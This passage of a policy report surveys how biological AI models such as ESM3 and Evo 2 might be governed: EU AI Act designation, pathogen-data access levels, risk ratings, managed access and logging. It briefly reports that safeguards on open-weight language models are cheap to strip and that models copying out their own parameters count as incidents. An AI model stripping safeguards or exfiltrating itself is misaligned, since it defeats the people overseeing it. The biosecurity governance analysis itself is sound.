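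The remaining route is designation, for which Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. They include a model's size, its training data and its types of input and output, such as biological sequences. Recital 110 counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic ones, and refers to lower barriers to developing weapons. Qureshi and colleagues, like Hopkins, think these passages show a clear concern with biological models. They make a good case, but the passages could also be meant only for models that are already general-purpose, such as a chatbot that has learned to work with DNA sequences.

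ESM3 would have to meet the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) before the Commission could designate it, because Article 51 applies only to such models. Qureshi and colleagues object to this order of steps because it can exempt a model from any assessment of its dangers for being too specialised. If ESM3 did meet the definition, the Commission would still have to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission treats this as a moving standard, so it would compare ESM3 with the models of 2026, and ESM3 can do very little of what a leading chatbot can. However, Annex XIII mentions separate capability thresholds for each type of input and output, which might let the Commission compare ESM3 with other protein models instead.

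### What coverage would bring

If ESM3 were treated as an ordinary general-purpose model, its provider's duties would mostly be paperwork. The provider would have to document the model's design, training data, computing and energy use for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, although a licence that allows free use only for research might not qualify. The public summary is the duty most relevant to biological risk, because outsiders could learn from it whether a developer had trained on virus sequences.

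A finding of systemic risk would add many more obligations. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, in some cases before training ends. It would have to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it found throughout the model's life. It would also have to protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission counts serious cyberattacks on a model as incidents, as well as leaks of its parameters and cases in which the model copies them out itself.

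These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. For general-purpose models it can now:

- demand information from the provider (Article 91);
- evaluate a model itself (Article 92);
- require changes, including safeguards or a recall from the market (Article 93);
- impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

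Together these give the Commission a right of inspection that the US order did not give the Commerce Department. A provider that does not follow the official code of practice may receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider complies. Companies that build on a model can also file complaints against its provider. None of this applies to ESM3 while it remains outside Article 3(63).

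These powers could produce useful evidence for the larger versions of ESM3, because the Commission could ask the company what requests it had seen through its interface. They would achieve less with the open version, because its provider would have few incidents to report and could not fully recall the model.

Someone who retrains a covered model on a small set of new sequences would also normally avoid a provider's duties, because those apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and such retraining normally takes far less. For ESM3, even the duty to evaluate the model would take effect years after its release, because the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

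### Proposals for closing the gap

Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to read Article 3(63) broadly, treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model and designate it under Article 51. This would need no new law and could in principle also cover the open version, since designation has no minimum number of operations. But a provider could challenge the decision, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Hopkins also warns that deciding model by model could leave several capable models unregulated, and prefers general guidance.

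The Commission could provide that guidance by revising the guidelines, which it can do alone. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or creating a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one specialised field. Dropping the requirement would make the test too broad, because chess and weather models trained with more than 10²³ operations would then meet it and their makers would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. A test of breadth within a field seems more suitable. But if the Commission also kept the 10²³ threshold, the open version of ESM3 would still fall outside the test, so a revision would need a lower threshold for such fields or none at all.

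The Commission has allowed for such changes. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality, says it may consider benchmarks in future, and has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary. In late August 2026, its download page still had only the July 2025 text.

An amendment to Article 51 would be more robust. It could let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not the model is general-purpose. This would remove the dispute over generality and cover small models as well as large ones. But it would need the agreement of Parliament and the member states, which usually takes a long time. They amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but that law's stated purpose was to simplify how the rules are implemented, which suggests limited willingness to add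 a new class of regulated models.

The fourth remedy uses export law. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers some biotechnology items but does not list the weights or software of biological AI models. Listing them would give authorities control over transfers to other countries. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that this would not address misuse inside the Union and would come too late for the open version.

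### The case for leaving such models outside

All four remedies make sense only if ESM3 is dangerous enough to justify the effort, which is disputed. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and say they based them on the model's documentation, without any measurement. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

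The open version is a particularly uncertain case. Before training it, Hayes and colleagues removed protein sequences unique to viruses and those of organisms and toxins on the US government's list of dangerous agents. They also disabled prompts about viruses and toxins. In their tests, the filtering substantially reduced the model's ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. Outside scientists who reviewed the model before release agreed unanimously that its benefits greatly outweighed its risks, though EvolutionaryScale had organised the review.

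Under the Act, the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model that has high-impact capabilities. But a developer that leaves dangerous material out of the training data could argue that its model never acquired those capabilities. A provider of a covered model would have to prove that to the Commission, whereas EvolutionaryScale had to convince only the reviewers it had chosen.

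The basic duties also have little to do with dangerous proteins, since they serve mainly to inform companies that build products on a model and to protect copyright holders. A small laboratory covered because of one protein model would still have to meet them. Universities may fall outside the Act, which applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Hopkins responds to worries about research by arguing that the Act's tiers would confine the strict duties to the most powerful models. That argument is more convincing for compute thresholds than for designation, where the Commission would decide which models count as powerful.

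### The proposed European Biotech Act

The Commission has also proposed a law that would address biological models by field. The *European Biotech Act*, dated 16 December 2025, mainly aims to make European health biotechnology more competitive through faster clinical trials and easier access to finance. It would also encourage the use of AI in biotechnology. But the Commission notes that wider access to biotechnology increases the potential for misuse, and the proposal includes measures against misuse.

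According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the act would set up an independent Advisory Group on Biosecurity to track the capabilities and risks of "AI models in biological applications" and help prepare guidance. The Commission would have to monitor "biological systemic risk" from these models and propose ways to reduce it. The Commission and the member states would take measures in response to qualified alerts about a risk.

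This trigger is based almost entirely on domain. As White & Case describes it, it depends on a model's application to biology, so it would cover ESM3 at any size, without a dispute about language or generality. The duty to monitor falls on the Commission and its advisers, not on developers. How much they could learn would depend on whether the final law lets them demand information from model makers, as Article 91 of the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

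The proposal is much stricter with companies that sell high-risk biotechnology products, such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. They would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimate need, keep records of transactions for three years and report suspicious ones within 24 hours. Fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent under the AI Act's rules for models.

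The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the text, according to the European Parliament's summary *European Biotech Act*. In 2026, White & Case described the process as at an early stage, with the law's final content open to negotiation.

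## Proposed controls on pathogen data used in training

A government could also restrict some of the data that developers use to train AI models, instead of the models themselves. In February 2026, researchers in biosecurity, medicine, statistics and law proposed this for new data on dangerous viruses. They published a short version in the journal *Science* and a more technical one as a workshop paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter access rules at each higher level.

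The controls depend on the kind of data a laboratory plans to produce. They take effect before any model exists, so nobody has to count training operations or decide whether a protein model is general-purpose. In 2024, some of the same authors proposed that the government test models trained on especially sensitive data, but they did not specify which data counted as especially sensitive. The levels mainly serve to define it.

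More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) incorrectly reports that they endorsed the framework.

### The five levels

The level depends on what an AI system could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open to anyone |
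| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with a log of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Users must also have an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses from families that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Users must also get approval for the particular use |
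| BDL-4 | Data on variants, from families that could cause human pandemics, that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Users must also pass screening in advance |

The BDL names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems do not correspond, so an experiment in a level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

BDL-1 data describes what a virus consists of. The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which links a virus's genes or proteins to what they do. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's authors, guesses that about 99 per cent of biological data would stay at BDL-0. She thinks BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, but adds that nobody has counted and that much less is known about private laboratories than about government-funded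 ones.

### Why the authors start with data

Biologists routinely publish their models and build on each other's work, which, according to Pannu, has made it hard to apply security measures to the models themselves. The group therefore looked for a control that would allow models to remain open. Her co-author Moritz Hanke makes a similar argument in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026). Chatbots can also refuse requests they recognise as dangerous, but protein models cannot tell what a user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that most of the protection must therefore come from controls outside the model.

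Controlling training data is promising if a model's abilities depend closely on that data and the most sensitive data is hard to obtain. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that both are true. Computing power and code are widely available, but measuring what a mutation does to a virus takes a laboratory, money and skilled people. Pannu and colleagues note that automated laboratories are taking over more of this work, so the data may become easier to obtain.

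Restricting data could even make it safer to publish models. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that if the data needed to add a dangerous ability were hard to get, developers could worry less about what others might do with an open model. Scientists already accept similar limits on access to health records and human genetic data, as Pannu (2025) told a House of Representatives subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*.

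### Models trained without viral data

Some developers, including those of the first Evo and of ESM3's open version, have already voluntarily excluded viral data from training. The Evo 2 team again left out viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those that infect bacteria. The team's stated aim, quoted by Iraola Iribarren, was to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

These developers had to decide for themselves what to remove, because no government-backed expert panel had given guidance on which data was dangerous. Others have chosen to train on pathogen data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, for example, presents a language model built specifically for viruses.

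The exclusions also provide evidence of how much a model's abilities depend on its training data. The evidence is clearer for ESM3, which lost ability on viral proteins, because its developers also trained a version with the viral data for comparison. The Evo 2 team trained no unfiltered version. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says its performance on the excluded viruses was "effectively random", but exclusion may not explain all of that, because databases contain far fewer viral sequences than cellular ones. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that ESM models represent viral proteins as unusual whether developers excluded them or had few of them.

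A more systematic experiment followed in October 2026, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on training sets with and without viral proteins. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion. Two of the researchers, including Maiwald, had also worked on the data-level proposal.

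In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predicted ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among models trained on viral proteins, the correlation on viral proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Among models trained without them, the gain was only 0.071, or about 36 per cent as large, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, the two groups' gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

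The filtering worked better for some viruses than for others. In this test, its effect was statistically clear only for the two largest models and came mostly from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For some other families, there was almost no loss in performance. In a separate test of how well the models predicted hidden parts of a sequence, the filtering mostly affected predictions for human viruses that were not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern.

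Maiwald and colleagues also found that training a model later on the kind of data that was excluded can restore the abilities it lost. This is a reason to control the data itself, since a developer who leaves it out of training cannot stop others from adding it back.

The experiment also shows that a compute threshold would help little here. By the usual formula, the largest of these models took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than 6 per cent of the biology threshold in the 2023 US order.

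However, this evidence mainly concerns sequences, which the proposal puts at BDL-1. The stricter levels assume that functional data contributes most to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues make this assumption because they consider cells and organisms too complex and noisy for anyone to predict how a virus will behave from its genes alone. They present their levels as hypotheses and acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness using only sequences. They write that the framework will need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

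*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a broader doubt among some experts, who point out that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data. Maiwald and colleagues ran experiments that added or withheld sequences, and doing the same with functional data would help settle the matter. Until then, the case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is plausible but mostly theoretical.

### What an overseer could see

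An authority that regulates models often has to rely on a developer's own account of what data it trained on. Under the proposed data levels, the data's holder would know who had obtained it. From BDL-1 upwards, the holder would keep a log of who opened or changed a dataset, when and how, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. Users would record what they wanted the data for. Software would look for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads or a suspicious download a week before somebody leaves a job. It could do this without reading anyone's research.

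At BDL-1 and BDL-2, users could still take away copies of the data, and the holder could not see what they did with them. From BDL-2 upward, hidden marks in the data might help officials trace a leak to its source, but Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such marks are hard to preserve when somebody edits the data or uses it in a laboratory.

From BDL-3 upward, the data would stay inside a secure research environment (a "trusted research environment" in the proposal). Researchers would send their code to the environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results would leave. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records in England, already works this way. Some environments also keep a public log of every job that researchers run on real data. If developers had to train models inside such an environment, an overseer could see which data went into each training run and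 who ran it. The 2023 US order would have relied on companies to report their own training.

The rules for the environment would also apply to the finished model. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. They suggest that the rules could also require safety tests before a model leaves the environment and make developers agree to safeguards on its use. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu says that developers should share models trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data only securely, since open release would defeat the purpose of controlling the data. That would require user checks like those proposed for finished biological tools. The framework would thus regulate models of any size trained on data at these levels.

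Parts of this system are untested. Existing secure environments mostly handle analysis of health data, and large training runs may need special computing clusters or help from big cloud companies. The proposal also calls for hardware that hides data even from system administrators, which the authors say may be very difficult or impossible to make work throughout a research project. It would also identify users by how they type and move the cursor, but this requires observing each person for months, which would be awkward for a visiting researcher. To make compliance affordable for small laboratories, the authors want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

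Pannu proposes that universities and research collaborations run the environments to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* instead recommends a Web of Biological Data under the Department of Energy, as a single point of entry for researchers. In December 2025, Pannu urged Congress to advance a bill based on that idea, which included tiers of access. The US national laboratories could be another option. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* says they already combine secure computing with laboratory work. A single holder would be easier to inspect, but a breach there could expose more data.

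### Who would classify the data

The scientist in charge of a project would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool. A committee at the institution or in the region would then review the classification within a guaranteed time. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, and the Board or a part of it would review the most concerning kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to government-funded researchers.

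This design responds to problems with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. NIH also oversees research that it funds, and delegates much of that oversight to committees at the institutions doing the research. Bloomfield and colleagues think this gives too much authority to people who aren't objective about the risks. Yet their system would also start with the researcher and, in many cases, an institutional committee. It would avoid the same weakness only if the Board's rules left those committees little to decide.

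Each level above BDL-0 currently covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn certain things. The proposal itself criticises that phrase as too vague where it appears in existing US policy on dual-use research. Under the proposal, the Board is expected to replace it with objective criteria, such as the virus family, the traits under study and the quantity of data. Such criteria would be easier to apply, but they could become outdated, as the pathogen lists used in biosafety do. An experiment can also produce a variant that nobody expected, so a classification made in advance may need changing later.

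If Congress did not act, NIH could introduce a first version of the controls through its own rules. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss conditions on NIH grants as one means of enforcement. But these conditions would not cover privately funded laboratories, where there is the least information about who produces sensitive data. The paper does not propose specific penalties.

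### Data that is already public

The framework covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. This greatly limits what BDL-1 could achieve, because a developer who wanted a model to learn general patterns in viruses could still train it on older sequences. The sequences that the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out came from existing collections, which would remain open. But a laboratory that sequenced a new sample of a common animal virus would have to put the result behind a login.

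The proposal is stronger for functional data, because new experiments could add much to the public data. Pannu suspects that the few laboratories producing BDL-4 data already limit access to it informally. If so, formal rules would barely change who can use the data, but they would create records that outsiders could inspect.

### Other countries

Data crosses borders as easily as model weights do. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules. According to the summary of the podcast by Rozenshtein and colleagues, the United States could make a useful start alone because it produces most of the high-level data. Pannu also expects China to see the benefit. She argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state because a government would struggle to protect its own population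 from it.

Even so, a shared interest in preventing pandemics would not let either government check what the other's laboratories hold. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model may have gained from proprietary or state-controlled data. American secure environments would make this problem worse for other countries unless the United States let foreign researchers or inspectors in.

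### Vaccines and outbreaks

The most serious harm from these controls could be to vaccine research and disease tracking. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak".

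*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise supports the proposal, considers how this exception would have worked in early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were using such work to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the functional data from that period might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

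The post calls for an exception that does not depend on slow deliberation. An automatic exception for every new human virus would be fast, but it would also release data on viruses that never spread widely, and the authorities could not take that data back.

An exception for outbreaks would not help research done before an outbreak begins. Pannu notes that COVID-19 vaccine designers knew in 2020 to target the spike protein because of years of work on SARS-CoV-1, a related virus that had caused an earlier outbreak. Under the framework, researchers would have to apply for access to new functional data of that kind. She argues that a shared secure environment could help them by bringing scattered datasets together, but this would depend on quick approvals, and the NIH committees have often been slow.

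## Risk ratings and managed access for biological AI tools

A regulator could also assess a biological AI tool after it is built and set developers' duties according to what the tool can do, regardless of the data or computing used to build it. Researchers have developed two parts of such a system. The Global Risk Index of 2025 rates tools by their potential for misuse. A framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit in Washington, sets checks on prospective users according to a tool's risk level. Both are voluntary, so developers don't have to act on a high rating.

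### The Global Risk Index

Webster and colleagues published the index in September 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team chose the tools. They defined eight categories, from protein engineering and vaccine design to automating experiments. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, making 1,131 from 76 countries. Of these, 367 seemed to have capabilities at the frontier of the field. The team picked 57 of them to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

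They then assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these into a composite score. One such capability is predicting which mutations might help a virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers need these predictions, but an attacker might want them too. Maturity and availability matter because a finished tool that anyone can download is more worrying than an equally capable prototype that only one laboratory can run.

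RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 required no immediate action. According to Zakaria, over 60 per cent of the red tools are open source, which would be at least eight of the 13.

The 13 tools in the red group make up 23 per cent of the 57 assessed, but this share can't be applied to all biological AI tools because the team deliberately chose from the most advanced ones. The method may also partly explain the high share of open tools in the red group. If availability raises the score, an open tool is more likely to be rated red than a closed one with the same capabilities.

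### Ratings as a legal trigger

A law could require measures such as independent testing or restricted access for every red tool. Unlike a compute threshold, such a rule would not depend on a model's size. But the index was meant to help choose tools for closer study, and Zakaria recommends that evaluators test the priority tools in greater depth, including by red-teaming. A developer who faced legal duties because of a red rating could reasonably ask for those tests first.

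Ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing an observatory that would search the web for new tools and use a language model to help experts decide which to assess. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments. Some secrecy makes sense, since a full account of the most dangerous tools would help an attacker choose one. But secrecy would be awkward if ratings triggered legal obligations, because a developer would struggle to contest a rating without seeing the reasons for it.

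RAND also plans a calculator that would let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though it would not certify them as safe. Another RAND project, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), covers only the risks of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses, whereas the index rates whole tools.

### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. A tool's developer first considers how far someone could use the tool for any of a list of harmful purposes adapted from the index. The risk level can then rise if the developer used new experimental data, if the tool can produce designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across a wide range of organisms.

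The access rules depend on the risk level and the form of access. A developer can give users the full model, including its weights, or keep it on a host's computers and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
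| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

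These levels can rank models in the opposite order from a compute threshold. The gene-therapy model is narrow and could be quite small, but it ranks above a general model that may have needed far more computing power.

Some models, such as the large version of ESM3, are hard to assign to a level. ESM3's breadth and the new fluorescent protein it designed both count towards a higher level. But they matter less if the model cannot do anything useful to an attacker, and two careful developers could disagree about whether it can. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment.

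Developers also have an incentive to choose a low level, because most scientific journals and many funders want authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. Nobody reviews the developer's choice, so the framework has the same weakness as other rules that let firms decide whether they are covered.

Companies already use tiered access, often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein model AlphaFold 3 through an API but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

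### Checking the users

The checks accumulate as the requirements become stricter:

- For an identifiable, legitimate user, the provider runs an automatic check of an email address or phone number. It also looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools.
- If the user also needs a reason for access, the provider confirms their identity more firmly, for instance by video call or government identification. It checks that they belong to the scientific community, through publications, conferences or their employer's work.
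- If the user needs a specific project, the provider examines the plans too. It can ask for grant documents or proof of the institution's support, or contact somebody else there who knows the project.

Carter and Butchello based these checks on how DNA sellers screen customers, although sellers often ask for more when a customer orders a high-risk sequence.

Several interviewees worried that such checks favour well-known, well-funded institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. The framework therefore lets a provider accept a reasonable explanation when the usual proof is missing, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than a program to make the decision. This flexibility makes access fairer, but an impostor would also prepare a plausible explanation. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all because they fear their research interests will make them targets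 for funding cuts or intimidation.

Few university groups have the staff to check users year after year. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow the access rules. A developer who ignored the rules might lose this help but would face no other penalty.

### A university laboratory asks for a high-risk tool

Suppose a doctoral student in a virology laboratory wants to find out whether an existing vaccine is likely to work against new variants of a virus. The best tool for this is at level 4, and its developer offers it through a hosting platform. Under NTI's framework, the request might go like this:

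1. The platform confirms the student's university email address and checks that the laboratory exists.
2. A member of staff speaks to the student by video and looks at identification. The student has published nothing yet, so the platform accepts a letter from the supervisor, whose publications are easy to find.
3. The student explains the vaccine question. This is a sufficient reason for access through the API, so the platform does not need to see a grant or a project plan.
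4. Six months later the group wants to retrain the model on its own measurements and asks for the weights. The platform now asks for the grant documents and calls a colleague at the university who knows the project. The group signs a licence that forbids it to pass the model on.

After the third step, the platform can still see every request and close the account, but after the fourth it cannot see what the group does with its copy. If the student leaves with the weights on a disk, the platform and the university might not notice. The platform could reduce this risk by letting the group retrain the model through the API, which some APIs allow. It could also restrict the weights to protected computers from which nobody can export them, much as the proposed data levels would do for sensitive pathogen data.

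None of these checks would stop a scientist with a real post and grant who intended harm. Only monitoring how that person used the tool could reveal the intent.

### What a host can log

Several of NTI's interviewees said that even a simple count of requests can reveal unusual use. A host could ask its heaviest users for further proof of identity. It can also screen requests, for example by flagging a user of a general protein tool who asks for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. The host can then log the flag, contact the user or refuse to produce the output. A few participants suggested a link to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello say many of these methods are underdeveloped.

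In the laboratory example, flagging queries about dangerous pathogens would be of little use, since a vaccine group may ask about one every day. A change of subject, such as a sudden interest in a virus that the application never mentioned, would be more informative. The host can notice such a change only if it knows what the user originally planned, so the user's initial explanation helps with monitoring as well as the decision on access.

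A host's log covers only that host's tools. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record that would follow a design from one tool to the next. Each entry would contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so if anyone altered an old entry, the codes would no longer match. A cryptographic key tied to the user's hardware would sign the records, and a shared log would accept additions but not deletions. A company asked to make a piece of DNA could then check how it was designed.

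Berke and colleagues consider this technology mature. The greater obstacles, in their view, are that no organization exists to run the shared system, the burden falls unevenly on researchers, and too few institutions can review the records and act on them. They want policymakers to design the governance before anyone invests more in the technology.

Such a trail would also depend on the software that creates it, and someone running an open model could switch the recording off. A missing record would look suspicious only if most legitimate designs came with one, which is far from the case today.

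Once a model's weights are public, this logging is impossible, and users can also remove screening systems and watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output). In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found removing the safeguards from open-weight general language models "pretty trivial and low-cost". Once safeguards are removed, an overseer might learn of misuse only at a later physical step, such as an order for DNA.

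### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI has also compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 3.2 per cent have any documented safeguard, and 2.5 per cent have a documented risk assessment. Leading language models such as GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI included because they can do biological work, account for much of both figures. Of the language models, 95 per cent have safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models (about 17 out of more than 1,100).

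The few biological models with safeguards mostly rely on measures taken before release. About two-thirds use safety techniques applied after the main training run, and about a third were trained on data that excludes dangerous sequences. Only 6 per cent, or about one model, filters requests or outputs during use.

Language models extracted most of the information from scientific papers, so the database may contain errors, though Epoch AI's researchers checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. They did not assess whether the safeguards work. Like Epoch AI's earlier survey, the database largely omits drug companies' private models. Many biological tools pose too little risk to need safeguards, so a low percentage of tools with safeguards does not prove neglect. The percentage among high-risk tools would be more useful, but Epoch AI has removed the safeguard information from the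 public version. Researchers and others with a legitimate interest can ask for it, which is a simple form of managed access.

Only 3.8 per cent of models, or about 45, are available solely through an API, where a host can manage access. Developers have published the weights of 23 per cent, while 58 per cent have open code for running them and 46 per cent have open training data. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Most biological models are small, so computing power may not be much of an obstacle. Withholding the weights therefore offers little protection unless the training data is hard to get.

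About a fifth of the models in the database are retrained versions of existing ones, and 58 of them build on Meta's ESM-2 protein models. Retraining can add abilities, so each retrained version would need its own rating, even if the original model was rated low.

### Agents that combine tools

Rating tools one at a time can also miss abilities they have only in combination. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, raises this problem in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). An AI agent is a language model that can plan, remember and operate other software. It might pass designs from one biological tool to another for scoring, then send the best ones back for improvement.

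If every tool in such a chain is at level 1 or 2, NTI's framework allows anyone to use them all through APIs without an identity check. A few of NTI's interviewees noted that basic user checks could help keep language models and other automated programs out of hosted tools, which is an argument for checks at level 2 as well.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can perform initial interactions with biological tools. This is far from running a complete design project, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of the agents' ability to design. The Forum expects agents to coordinate more of the work in the near future and doubts that safeguards built into individual tools will be enough.

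The company that runs the agent can see the whole sequence of requests, including which tools the agent called, what code it ran and what data it opened, while the host of each tool sees only the requests that reach it. The Forum recommends monitoring the whole sequence because a single request may look harmless. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor account activity.

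A law could therefore require whoever runs the agent to log tool use, and base the trigger on the workflow instead of its parts. That would still leave out agents built on open-weight language models, which people can run on their own computers. A cautious user could also divide the work among several companies' agents. According to a RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, requests spread over several AI models, DNA companies and suppliers may each look ambiguous but form a clear pattern when combined. Combining them would take a central system for sharing information, which RAND concludes no single organisation could provide alone.

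### The dispute over the risk

Managed access costs money and slows research, so the case for it depends on how much danger biological AI tools add. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk.

The assessment of language models relied mainly on studies in which people planned an attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant advantage from the chatbot. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not publish full details. These studies tested models that are now old, and they did not cover protein or DNA models.

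Peppin and colleagues had no comparable experiments on biological tools and instead argued from the tools' technical weaknesses. Several studies had found that protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2 were less useful for designing drugs than shapes measured in the laboratory. Such models learn patterns and cannot take account of temperature or acidity. If they often fall short in drug design, they are also unlikely to be reliable for designing weapons. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and Guerra likewise describes getting information from a model as a small part of a long process.

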